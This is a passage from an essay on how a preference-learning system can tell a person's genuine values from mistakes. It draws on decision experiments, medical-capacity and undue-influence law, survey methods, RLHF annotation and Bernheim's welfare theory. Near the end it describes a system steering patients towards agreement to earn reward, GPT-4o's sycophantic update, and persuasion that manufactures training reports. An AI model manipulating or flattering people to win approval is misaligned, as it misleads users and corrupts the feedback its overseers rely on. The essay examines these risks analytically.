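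An online study then tested that rule on 451 Americans. People who had selected the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is statistically solid, but the corresponding figures in the original laboratory data were about 71% and 17%. Participants also seem to have understood the rules poorly. Since 78% selected the rule and 51% selected its opposite, at least 29% must have selected both, though they contradict each other.

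Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules but fail to recognise violations of complicated ones. Three of the four rules without a reliable effect involve mixing gambles together. The fourth, making the same choice each time, is very simple, but so few people selected its opposite that the comparison provides little evidence.

Herweg and colleagues found stronger evidence against the rules. They removed the opposite rules, called each remaining rule a "choice assistant", and displayed the gambles so that their 237 subjects in Bonn could see what they might miss. In this example, a random draw selects one of the columns:

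| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble Y | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

X has the better odds. Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but X has a 42% chance of paying €9 and Y has only a 38% chance. In the last column, however, someone who chose X gets nothing and sees that Y would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret has a reason to choose Y.

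Everyone could later revise all their decisions, including those that didn't conflict. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either definition, 70% were intentional. But when the violation was choosing the gamble with worse odds, intentional violations and mistakes were about equally common.

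### Why the experiments disagree

One reason is whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected a rule and then broken it, which leaves out anyone who rejected the rule from the start. When Herweg and colleagues dropped those people from their own data, the results moved a long way towards mistakes:

| Rule | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, only those who first selected the rule |
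|---|---|---|
| Take the gamble with better odds | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Treat gambles with identical odds alike | 75% | 45% |
| Ignore a shared outcome, whatever it is | 91% | 63% |

In an earlier version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) said that their findings also held under Nielsen and Rehbeck's method of analysis. The later figures support only a weaker claim.

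The experiments also gave people different reasons to follow the rules. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, quoted by Herweg's team, objected that presenting a simple rule is an implicit argument for following it, and that Nielsen and Rehbeck gave no argument against. A sensible rule may also look better next to a silly one. In the Bonn experiment, which had no silly rules, people selected the rules only 61% of the time.

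Another 112 subjects saw the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and chances. None of them chose worse odds, whereas 52% of those who saw the original displays had done so at least once. But most of the clear violations of the other three rules were still intentional.

The two teams were largely answering different questions. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked whether people who accept a rule but break it give up the rule or the choice. Herweg and colleagues asked how many of the people who break a rule accept it. A learner needs both answers for the person whose values it is learning, and it can't infer from an average whether that person accepts the rule.

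### A procedure for a learner

The experiments suggest a way to run the test:

1. Ask the person whether she wants her choices to follow the rule. On a separate occasion, ask about its opposite. If she accepts both, explain them again before going on.
2. Collect her answers to the conflicting questions separately, as she would normally give them.
3. Show her the answers together in the clearest form available. Say that the rule would have chosen differently, without calling either answer an error.
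4. Give the best argument for each answer, in random order.
5. Let her change either answer, drop the rule, say that it doesn't apply here, or leave everything alone. None of these should take more effort than the others.
6. Include some pairs of answers that don't conflict, to see how often she changes her mind for no apparent reason.

Kruse tested whether step 4 leads people to agree with whatever they read last. Some subjects saw only the argument against their choice, and others saw both arguments. The two groups were about equally likely to switch, so giving both sides needn't stop people from correcting themselves.

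What the learner should do next depends on her response:

| Her response | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| Accepts the rule and withdraws an answer | Discounts that answer |
| Drops the rule and keeps both answers | Keeps both, and treats the difference between the questions as something that may matter to her |
| Keeps the rule and both answers | Keeps both at full weight and marks the conflict as unresolved |

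In more than a third of Nielsen and Rehbeck's conflicts, people kept both the rule and the choice that broke it. They may not have misunderstood the conflict, since Gilboa and two co-authors have argued that it is natural to accept a rule in general and still make an exception. For example, someone can believe in keeping to a budget and still stand by their decision to have an expensive wedding.

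A person who leaves a conflict unresolved may also just be tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where people had more conflicts to resolve, the figures were 33% and 65%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A learner should therefore ask about a few important conflicts and return to the unresolved ones another day. If the person still keeps both conflicting answers, the learner should ask her before acting on either.

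### Surgery or radiation again

Suppose a patient reads the survival figures on Monday and chooses surgery, then reads the mortality figures on Thursday and chooses radiation. The learner first asks whether she wants her treatment to depend on which figures she reads, and she will almost certainly say no.

It then puts the leaflets side by side to show her that 90 people alive after surgery means 10 dead. It points out that more patients are alive after five years with surgery, while with radiation nobody dies during treatment and more patients are alive after one year. It also says that the survival wording may make the early deaths easy to overlook, and that the mortality wording may make them seem too important.

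If she says she added up the deaths wrongly and now wants surgery, the learner can discount Thursday's answer. If she says she hadn't taken in the ten early deaths and can't accept that risk, it should discount Monday's, even though the Milan results would have led it to trust that answer.

She may also say that both answers still seem right. Description invariance implies that she can't be right to give both, but she may have no settled view about how much the early risk matters, so the learner shouldn't pick an answer for her.

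Benjamin and colleagues provide the closest evidence for this use of the test, in a study of retirement investments. They asked people the same questions in different forms, then showed them how their answers conflicted, without naming any rule. On average, people revised their answers towards consistency. Most of the other experiments used gambles for small sums, at most $30 in Ohio and €60 in Bonn, whereas a patient has far more reason to think carefully and more reason to be frightened.

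### What regret adds

People sometimes revise a judgement without being asked, by regretting it. In Armstrong's example of what a learner could infer from this, someone has an equal chance of being given a sword or an iPhone. She says that she is happy with her gift if she gets the sword, and that she isn't if she gets the iPhone.

It seems obvious that she prefers the sword, but her words alone don't show it. In Armstrong's model, her reward has four parts:

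- a, for getting the sword instead of the iPhone
- b, for saying "I'm happy" instead of "I'm unhappy", whatever the gift
- c, for saying it after getting the sword
- d, for saying it after getting the iPhone

If she is rational, she says "I'm happy" after the sword because b + c is at least zero, and "I'm unhappy" after the iPhone because b + d is at most zero. Neither condition includes a, so she could prefer either gift. The learner can infer that a is positive only by making the normative assumption that expressions of regret are accurate.

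Even then, she might always do the opposite of what would serve her. In that case, she wants the sword, wants to hide this, and fails. To rule that out, the learner could watch whether she tries to get the sword. If her efforts and her words repeatedly agree, the simplest explanation is that she wants it and says so.

Armstrong's main reservation is that regret needs interpreting. What someone says about a present means less if the beloved but formal relative who gave it is in the room. A learner could ask the recipient later whether she meant it, but it would then have to trust that answer. A commenter on his essay imagined a person who regrets every choice, so that her regret would reveal nothing about what she prefers. Armstrong also warns that a system relying too heavily on regret would try only to minimise it. Such a system might hide from patients how the other treatment would have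 turned out.

It helps to separate regret about an outcome from regret about a decision. A patient whose cancer returns two years after surgery may wish she had chosen radiation, even though she chose well given what anyone knew at the time. If she says "I never read the second page", she is criticising how she decided, which is much better evidence of a mistake. The learner should also ask whether she would have regretted the alternative. In the cafeteria, Joe might also have regretted the fruit if he had chosen it over the cake.

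### What a revision can hide

People may change an answer out of deference. The opposite rules give a rough measure of how often this happens, because nobody has a good reason to obey them. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people changed their choices to fit standard rules in 47% of conflicts and to fit opposite rules in 20%. Deference doesn't obviously explain this gap of 27 percentage points. The gap was 14 points in the online replication by Bayle and colleagues and zero in Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study of independence. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the people who select an opposite rule may be unusual.

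Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave their online subjects puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, to measure how readily they stop to reflect. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule. Among those above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. If careful thought were the main cause of revision, we would expect the more reflective group to change their choices more often. People who changed their choices also made their first click sooner, after 28 seconds compared with 41 for those who dropped the rule. The faster group may have felt strongly that the rule was right or may have given in quickly, and we can't tell which from the data.

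Deference can't fully explain these revisions, though, because people were responding at least partly to the content of the arguments. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, 53% of the people who read Savage's argument came round to his position, while 36% of those who read Allais's came round to his. But this means a persuasive questioner could get different revisions by choosing different arguments.

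Failing to revise is weaker evidence than revising. Bayle and colleagues suggest that some errors may resist correction because people can't see them even after an explanation. In Ohio, people who had selected the rule against worse odds and then broken it left 49% of those conflicts unchanged. They may not have wanted worse odds in all of those cases.

The revised answer is also just another preference report. Nielsen and Rehbeck trust it more than the original because the person has strictly more information when she gives it. That is a reasonable normative assumption when the new information is a fact, such as that two leaflets contain the same figures. It is less secure when she has gained only an argument, because she may later hear a better one. Asking again until her answers stop changing doesn't fully solve this, since they may stop changing only because she is tired of the question.

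A learner should therefore record what prompted each revision. If the patient switches to surgery when she notices her arithmetic error, the learner can discount her earlier choice of radiation at once. If she switches while a surgeon is arguing for an operation, the learner should keep both answers and ask her again after the surgeon has left.

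## Judging the conditions under which a report was given

If a surgeon argues for an operation while a patient is saying which treatment she prefers, the patient's answer is doubtful whichever treatment she picks. People often discount a judgement because of how someone came to make it. They don't hold someone to a promise made to a robber at knifepoint, and they tell a friend who wants to resign at midnight after a quarrel to wait until morning. Neither reaction depends on whether the promise or the resignation was a good idea.

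A learner can often record the conditions under which a report was given, such as the wording of the question, the time of day and who else was in the room, without knowing anything about the person's values. A woman who wants far more solitude than most people can therefore pass a test based on these conditions as easily as anyone else, as long as she answers when she is rested and alone. Someone still has to decide which conditions count against an answer, and doctors, judges and survey researchers have long experience of doing so.

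### Capacity to decide

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out when an adult is unable to make a particular decision. An impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain must leave her unable to do at least one of the following:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate the decision by some means

Doctors must presume that an adult has capacity, and they can't treat an unwise decision as proof that she lacks it. They must also try to help her decide, for instance by explaining the options in simpler words.

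An earlier case shows how firmly English judges separate how a person reaches a decision from what the person decides. In 1993 a patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. He had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he had had a great career in medicine. His surgeon put his chance of surviving without the operation at about 15%. The High Court found that he understood this, believed it and could weigh it, and forbade the hospital to amputate without his consent.

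Fear is harder to classify. In 1997 the Court of Appeal considered a pregnant woman who had agreed to a caesarean but panicked at the anaesthetist's needle. The judges accepted that fear of an operation can be a rational reason to refuse it, but found that her panic had temporarily left her unable to think about anything else. They required less than Firth, whose ideal observer had to be calm. A patient who dreads dying on the operating table, but can explain what each treatment offers and why the early deaths matter to her, is weighing her fear along with the other considerations.

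A learner can check understanding and memory by asking the patient to describe the options in her own words, and again ten minutes later. But the standard for capacity is low, because doctors use it to decide whether they may override someone. The Milan students who counted 108 deaths in 100 patients would presumably have met it. Doctors must still consider the wishes and feelings of a patient who lacks capacity, so a learner that followed their practice would give her report less weight without ignoring it.

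### Threats and undue influence

Some people can weigh the facts well but are under pressure from someone else. Courts set aside an agreement for duress when one side obtained it through an illegitimate threat. In 1973 the Privy Council heard an appeal from Australia about a businessman who had signed a deed after his company's chairman threatened to have him killed. He also had sound commercial reasons to sign and might have signed without the threat. The majority still ruled in his favour because the threat was one of his reasons for signing. To win, the chairman would have had to prove that the threat made no difference.

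A learner that copied this rule would discard any report that pressure contributed to. Courts can be this strict because someone who makes death threats has little ground to complain about losing the deal. But a learner that discards a true report loses evidence about the victim, so it is better to ask her again once the pressure has gone.

Annotators can face a much milder form of pressure. One of the design choices Coyne lists is removing annotators who give too many unexpected answers, which gives the others a reason to report what they think most people will say.

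A person can be unduly influenced without being threatened. In 1992 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a pregnant woman who had been in a car accident. After spending time alone with her mother, a devout Jehovah's Witness, she told hospital staff that she didn't want a blood transfusion. Staff had also given her the impression that she was unlikely to need one. When her condition became critical, the judges allowed the doctors to give her blood. One of them, Lord Donaldson, suggested looking at how far illness, pain or drugs had weakened the patient's will and how close she was to the person persuading her.

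English courts presume undue influence in a gift or contract when one person placed trust in the other and ordinary motives don't easily explain the transaction. The trusted person must then show that the other decided freely, for instance after independent advice. An elderly woman can give her carer a box of chocolates without raising the presumption, but if she gives him her house, he will have to show that she decided freely. Judges therefore consider the size of a gift when deciding whether to inquire, but whether the gift stands depends only on the conditions under which she made the decision.

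### Wording, order and fatigue

Survey researchers study conditions that change people's answers without anyone intending it. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in communist reporters to send home the news as they saw it. About 37% of people asked this first said yes, compared with 73% of those who had just answered the same question about American reporters in communist countries. The usual explanation is that the earlier question made people think about fairness. Fairness is a good consideration, so the higher figure isn't obviously the distorted one.

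Answers also depend on what people are willing to admit. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), the economist Douglas Bernheim describes pilot surveys in which very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, though ratings that low were common for past happiness. The surveys also asked one group how happy they would feel after some misfortune, and another how happy they would say they were. The second group gave higher numbers.

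Annotators are especially prone to fatigue because their work is repetitive. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), a paper on taking annotators' mood and fatigue into account when assigning work, recommends keeping everything in the same place on the screen, removing the need to scroll, and randomising the order of the items. Random order spreads the answers given while tired evenly across the questions and lets designers compare early and late answers to the same question, though annotators still get tired.

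*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that annotators' states of mind could bias a reward model. The idea comes from a psychological theory that people use their current feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging. An annotator who is miserable at work might find a chatbot's reply colder than she otherwise would. This is still a hypothesis, and the size of any effect on models is unknown.

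D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because designers elicit, filter and combine human judgements, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a model may produce. They read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, focusing on how designers choose and instruct annotators. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards on whether ratings measure what they should, which population the annotators represent, and how designers combine and interpret the results.

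Instructions can keep a rating from reflecting an annotator's own values, even when she is not tired or under pressure. Designers tell annotators in advance what counts as a good answer. If the guidelines favour cautious answers, an annotator who prefers blunt answers will still mark the blunt ones down. Her rating is good evidence about the guidelines but tells a learner almost nothing about her values. A learner should therefore check whether annotators were asked for their own judgement or the designers' before it examines the conditions of a report.

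In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some ratings aren't preferences, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion. They found that annotators in two RLHF datasets were inconsistent in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

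That is strong evidence that choosing which reports to admit affects what a model learns, but much weaker evidence that the remaining reports are the right ones. Some annotators may have been inconsistent because they were careless, but others may have been inconsistent because the cases were hard.

### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Bernheim and his fellow economist Antonio Rangel made the choice of admissible reports the centre of a theory of welfare. As Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, explains, the theory defines welfare directly in terms of choice. It therefore doesn't require anyone to reconstruct hidden objectives, as preference purification does. An analyst first sets aside the choices that don't deserve deference, and then applies this rule to the rest:

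x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, counting only admissible choices.

In this theory, a frame is a condition that affects what someone chooses but has no direct bearing on her well-being. The wording of a leaflet is a frame if the patient doesn't care about it for its own sake. The table shows what the rule implies for the patient who chooses surgery after reading the survival figures and radiation after reading the mortality figures.

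| Admissible answers | Chose surgery over radiation? | Chose radiation over surgery? | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | None |
| Survival wording only | Yes | No | Surgery is better |
| Mortality wording only | No | Yes | Radiation is better |

The rule doesn't rank the treatments when both answers are counted. Excluding either answer produces a ranking, but that ranking depends entirely on which answer is excluded.

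The rule can still be useful when both answers count. Suppose the patient could also refuse treatment, and never does after reading either leaflet. Then both surgery and radiation are better for her than no treatment. With prices, the rule gives a range. If a student wants $7.12 to give up a coffee mug but would choose $3.12 over a mug if offered either, the mug is worth somewhere between those amounts to him. A learner could safely buy him one for $2 but not for $5.

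Excluding frames can only narrow such a range or leave it unchanged, so designers who want definite answers have an incentive to exclude too many. Bernheim thinks analysts should admit the ambiguity until they find evidence for excluding a frame.

### Why this rule, and what it needs

Bernheim shows that this is the only rule that meets three requirements:

1. It never ranks options in a circle.
2. If a person never chooses y when x is available, x ranks above y.
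3. If she chooses an option in an admissible decision, nothing else on offer there ranks above it. Otherwise her choice was a mistake, and the analyst should already have excluded it.

Suppose another rule ranks x above y when this one doesn't. Then she must have chosen y over x in at least one admissible decision, so the other rule breaks the third requirement. The second requirement prevents the other rule from leaving out any ranking this one gives. The two rules are therefore the same.

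The rule can't produce a circular ranking if the person has made an admissible choice from all the options in the circle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. If she chose A from all three, she chose it with C available, which contradicts the ranking of C above A. Choosing B or C leads to the same kind of contradiction. But annotators in RLHF often compare only two answers at a time, and if someone's pairwise choices form a cycle, the ranking will too. A learner should therefore sometimes offer all the conflicting options together.

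The word "never" also causes trouble with noisy data. A person who picks the better option 99.3% of the time has about an even chance of picking the worse one at least once in 100 questions, and a single slip removes the ranking. So a learner has to repeat each question and work out what the person usually chooses under each frame before applying the rule.

Ambiguity doesn't always matter in practice. When American employers change the default contribution to a pension plan, for example from nothing to 3% of pay, many workers accept the new default. They behave as if opting out would cost them a lot of money, whereas under other frames the cost might look tiny. Yet when Bernheim and two co-authors estimated the benefits of various defaults, their choice of which frames to admit made surprisingly little difference, because only the workers who opt out incur the cost, and on average their cost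 is low.

### Telling a frame from a preference

The rule works only if the analyst knows which conditions people don't care about. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norman orders lunch for a meeting a week away. He orders one lunch if he has just eaten and another if he is hungry. The natural view is that he cares only about the lunch and that the time of ordering is a frame. But he might also care about when he orders, and then his two orders don't conflict.

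The problem is worse when people care about the act of choosing. Bernheim imagines someone who can split a cash prize equally with a partner or keep it all. He splits it to avoid feeling guilty, although he would be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize. His choices can't reveal this, because he would also feel guilty about choosing to let someone else decide. Similarly, a patient might choose radiation to avoid blaming herself for a death on the operating table, but be glad if her doctor chose surgery.

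In practice, Bernheim would assume that people care only about what they end up with unless there is reason to think otherwise, and would ask them where necessary. This approach is sensible for the leaflet but riskier for a system that makes decisions on people's behalf, because being responsible for a decision is one of the things people most often care about.

### Misunderstanding the options

In his later work, Bernheim defines a mistake without referring to anyone's true preferences. Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but wrongly remembers that the yellow one contains bananas, and picks it. Her choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

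- She has misunderstood the options, given the information available to her. He calls this characterisation failure.
- She would choose something else if she understood them.

Norma meets the first condition, but she meets the second only if she would take the red box after another look. If she likes pears more than apples, she picked the right box for the wrong reason. The second condition makes this test stricter than the Privy Council's rule on threats, which applies even though the businessman might have signed anyway.

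Bernheim applies the definition to American visitors in London who look left and step in front of a bus. They know that traffic comes from the right, and an onlooker who pulls one of them back can expect thanks. Bernheim doesn't accept regret alone as evidence, so Norma has to say that she forgot about the pears, not just that she wishes she had picked the apples.

The test applies to what people believe about their options, not to how they value the results. Bernheim argues that economists have shown many judgements about means to be faulty, but none about ends. He thinks critics who claim that people value something too much are usually either pointing to a consequence those people overlooked or disagreeing with them about what makes a good life.

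Suppose an analyst asks Norman to price two investments. Asset A is $10 that earns 6% a day, compounded, for 15 days. Asset B pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth almost the same, since $10 × 1.06^15 is $23.97, but Norman would pay up to $18 for B and only $14 for A. He may have forgotten that interest earns interest, in which case A would seem to be worth only $19 at the end. Or the two descriptions may have made him think about different things. The analyst can't tell which from the prices alone, but if he fails a short quiz on compound interest, she has grounds to exclude his price for A and keep his price for B.

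Bernheim criticises a well-known study of sales tax for this sort of guess. Shoppers bought less when the price tags included tax than when the shop added it at the till, and the researchers treated the purchases under the ordinary tags as mistakes. But their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Shoppers may have forgotten it in the aisle, or seeing it on the tag may have made them think about giving money to the government. The researchers needed evidence for the first explanation before treating the purchases as mistakes.

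Another approach is to ask the question in a form that prevents the misunderstanding. Some people will pay less for a bet on heads after a run of heads, apparently because they think tails is due. If the experimenter renames the two sides after every toss without revealing which is which, nobody can make that error. This can be safer than teaching people. In a study by Bernheim and two colleagues, a lesson on compound interest improved people's knowledge and moved their valuations in the right direction, but didn't improve the quality of their decisions overall, because people had responded to the lesson's motivational parts rather than its explanation of interest.

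In the surgery example, a learner can ask each patient how many of every 100 surgical patients are alive after five years. A patient who says "none" after reading the mortality figures has misunderstood them. If she then chooses surgery after reading a clearer leaflet, her earlier choice of radiation meets both of Bernheim's conditions. The Milan experiments come close to showing this, but Macchi and Zulato gave the clearer wording to new respondents, so they didn't observe any student change her answer.

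Another patient might answer every factual question correctly and still choose a different treatment after reading each leaflet. Because she understands the facts, both of her choices are admissible, and the treatments remain unranked.

### Three tests compared

Factual questions reveal only the misunderstandings that the researcher thought to ask about. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compare this method with two broader ones, using experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's objectives and could always find the best option would choose differently. An improvable choice needn't be a mistake, since a shortcut can be worth taking when it saves effort.

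They divide the possible failures into misunderstanding the options, failing to find the best one, and pursuing the wrong objective. They doubt that any evidence could prove that someone is pursuing the wrong objective, which is a reason not to treat a sincere preference as an error.

Much of the study concerns two habits. People turn down gambles that would pay more on average, even when very little money is at stake. They may also prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30, though the second pair only divides the chances in the first pair by four. Economists call this the common ratio effect. The researchers asked whether these habits reflect improvable choices or real attitudes to risk, and the methods disagreed:

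| Method | Evidence that a choice is improvable | Verdict on the two habits |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | Wrong beliefs about the problem | Doesn't class them as improvable |
| Asking about confidence | Low confidence in the choice | Classes their absence as improvable |
| Pattern matching | The same pattern in similar tasks that have a correct answer | Classes them as improvable |

Low confidence was hard to interpret. People often reported it because they couldn't be sure the gamble would pay off, found the options about equally good, or saw no clear way to say which was better. None of these reasons implies that they thought they had chosen badly. Likewise, an annotator who reports low confidence in a comparison may have correctly judged that the options were close.

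Pattern matching had a different flaw. The tasks with correct answers involved no risk but looked like gambles, and some people mistook them for gambles. Among people who weren't confused, the habits were much weaker in the riskless tasks, and Bernheim and colleagues attribute what remained to causes that don't imply people could choose better in the real gambles.

Checking understanding worked best, but in the riskless tasks it missed a substantial share of the choices that could objectively have been improved. The researchers consider false alarms worse than misses, because other tests may still catch a missed error, whereas a false alarm can justify overruling someone who chose well. A learner with the same priorities should exclude a report when it finds a specific misunderstanding, but shouldn't assume that the remaining reports are free of error.

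### Thoma's defence

Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, objected that Bernheim and Rangel make the same assumption as the purifiers. Their ranking doesn't depend on context even though people's choices do, so they seem to believe in an inner rational agent whose preferences are merely incomplete. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, replies that Bernheim and Rangel's theory doesn't need such an agent.

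She starts from people's desires about the features of options, such as wanting a snack to be cheap, healthy and tasty. People combine these desires into a preference only when they have to choose. If someone never picks liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, that is good evidence that the other snacks serve their desires better. If they pick chocolate or bananas depending on which is at eye level, their desires may not be precise enough to favour either. On this view neither choice is an error. The ranking leaves chocolate and bananas unordered, either because the person's desires don't favour one or because there isn't enough evidence to tell which they favour.

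Thoma also argues for a high burden of proof for calling a choice a mistake. In her example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids mince pies because he doesn't know that they contain no meat. An economist with compelling evidence of both his tastes and his confusion can disregard his choice of an inferior snack. Someone who only suspects the confusion should defer to him.

This answers Sugden's objection, but Thoma leaves another worry open. If economists don't correct people's mistakes about what is ultimately good for them, it isn't clear why they should correct mistakes about how to get it. Whether they should seems to depend on what the correction leads to. A system that tells the vegetarian about the pie leaves the decision to him, but one that orders it without telling him takes over a choice he may have wanted to make himself.

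The rule also misses some biases, and Thoma's defence doesn't fix this. Someone's choices may agree in every admissible frame because all the frames share the same bias. Sen's deprived people, for example, may ask for little however anyone words the question. Bernheim would accept this consequence. If Norman never orders salad under any conditions, Bernheim is unwilling to believe an economist who claims that Norman really prefers it. But a learner has rarely tried all the conditions. Annotators who see every question through the same interface will answer consistently even if the interface misleads them.

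### When the learner influences the report

A learning system can create some of these conditions itself. Suppose a system recommends surgery and its designers reward it whenever the patient agrees. Judging by the original experiment, showing every patient the survival leaflet could raise agreement by up to 26 percentage points without improving anyone's treatment. If the system recommended radiation, it would get more agreement by showing the other leaflet.

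Flattery can also make ratings unreliable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively agreeable. The company later said that one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings may have been sincere, since people enjoy praise, but they were poor evidence that the answers were good.

Systems can also change people's minds by argument. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to give $50 to a charity he had never considered. He may have been right to give, since a good argument can teach people something. But a learner that can persuade people this way may be able to produce many of the reports it is supposed to learn from.

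Armstrong and Mindermann offer a definition that would separate teaching from manipulation. They say a system manipulates or overrides a person's preferences when it pushes her towards situations where her behaviour serves her reward function very badly. But to apply this definition we must know her reward function, which means we must already have separated her values from her errors. The table applies the definition to the five accounts of the patient whose answer changes with the leaflet. Her loss is how much higher the other treatment would have scored than the one she chose.

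| Account | Loss after survival leaflet | Loss after mortality leaflet | Manipulative leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values surgery | 0 | 1 | Mortality |
| Sign-reversed | 1 | 0 | Survival |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Anti-greedy | 1 | 1 | Neither is worse than the other |

A learner that already believes she values surgery will regard the survival leaflet as honest help, while one that believes the opposite will regard it as manipulation. The definition is clear, but a learner can't use it to decide which reports to trust, because applying it already requires trustworthy reports.

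The presumption of undue influence avoids part of this problem. Because the carer had the elderly woman's trust and gained from her gift, judges leave him to show that she decided freely, without first working out what she really wanted. Designers could likewise treat a report as suspect whenever the system both advised the person and benefited from her answer. They could then ask her again through a channel the system doesn't control, with a neutral leaflet or an independent doctor.

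They could also test her knowledge before and after she talks to the system. If she changes her mind and answers more factual questions correctly, she has probably learned something. If she changes her mind but knows no more, the system may have influenced her by some means other than informing her. This check won't catch a system that tells her only the true facts that favor the view it promotes, since both leaflets are accurate.

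Asking a person again is possible only if a person gave the report, and language models now judge a growing share of the comparisons used in training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that such a judge could pass a bias from its own answers into the labels, and so into the next model, with no human annotator involved. A quiz or a night's sleep won't remove that bias. Designers would have to compare the model's labels with reports that people gave under good conditions.

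### What each test leaves to judgement

A learner can look for signs of all these conditions, but people have to decide when a sign is serious enough to discount a report:

| Condition | Observable signs | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | She gets factual questions about the options wrong, and chooses differently after a clearer explanation | Which facts she needs to know |
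| Inability to weigh the facts | She can repeat the figures but can't say how they bear on her choice | When fear prevents a decision and when it is a reason for one |
| Threat | Someone will penalise her for one of the answers | Which penalties are illegitimate, and whether the threat must have changed her answer |
| Undue influence | Her answer changes after time with someone she depends on, especially someone who gains from it | Where advice ends and domination begins |
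| Wording or order | Randomly chosen groups answer differently | Which version to exclude, if either |
| Fatigue or mood | Her answers become faster or less consistent during a session | How large a decline justifies an exclusion |
| Instructions | Guidelines told her which answers to prefer | Whose values the ratings are supposed to represent |
| Influence by the learner | Her answer moves towards what the system gains from, while her knowledge stays the same | Whether the system informed her or manipulated her |

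## Modelling a known bias and correcting for it

A biased preference report can still be useful to a learner that knows what form the bias takes, because the learner can correct for the bias and keep the rest of the information in the report. Similarly, a cook can use a kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high if she knows about the fault and subtracts 200 grams.

In the Milan replication of the surgery experiment, only 20% of the students who read the mortality figures chose surgery. Suppose a quiz showed that 72 of every 100 readers had added up the running totals, and that all 72 chose radiation as a result. The other 28 understood the figures, and 20 of them, or 71%, chose surgery. If the readers who miscounted have much the same values as the rest, about 71% of the whole group would choose surgery once they understood the question. (The 72 is an invented number that makes the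 answer match what students chose after reading the clearer wording.)

This correction keeps answers that a stricter learner would discard, but its result depends heavily on the size of the bias. If only 60 readers had miscounted, 20 of the remaining 40 would have chosen surgery, and the clear majority would become a tie. If 78 had miscounted, the corrected share would be 91%.

### Inferring preferences and mistakes together

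Usually nobody has tested the person's errors separately, so the learner has to infer both her errors and her values from the same behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that does this for simulated people walking to lunch.

The main bias in the model is hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to whatever is available immediately. A reward that is d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how strongly a person discounts the future. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so she takes $100 now instead. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

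Alice lives near a vegetarian cafe and two identical doughnut shops. She sets off along the shortest path to the cafe, comes to the second doughnut shop and goes in. If she had only wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the first shop, which was closer. So either she chose her route very randomly or she set out for the cafe and gave in to temptation on the way. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

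Alice's lapse is evidence of how much she values each option. Suppose k is 1, and she starts four steps from the first doughnut shop and seven steps from the cafe. Let D be the full value of a doughnut to her and V the full value of the cafe.

- At the start she heads for the cafe, so V/8 is more than D/5, and V is more than 1.6 times D.
- Later she is one step from the second shop and three from the cafe. She goes in, so D/2 is more than V/4, and V is less than twice D.

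A learner that took her purchase at face value would infer that she prefers doughnuts. One that discarded it as a mistake would infer that she prefers the cafe, but not that she prefers it by less than two to one.

The program isn't given k in advance. It models many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how strongly they discount the future, whether they foresee their own lapses and how randomly they act. For each one, it computes the probability of the observed route and multiplies this by a prior probability. It keeps the whole range of explanations. If Beth's longer route passes a closed noodle shop, for example, the explanations include the possibility that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

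### Comparing the program with human judges

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with those of human judges, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in everyday situations. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the cafe twice before. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

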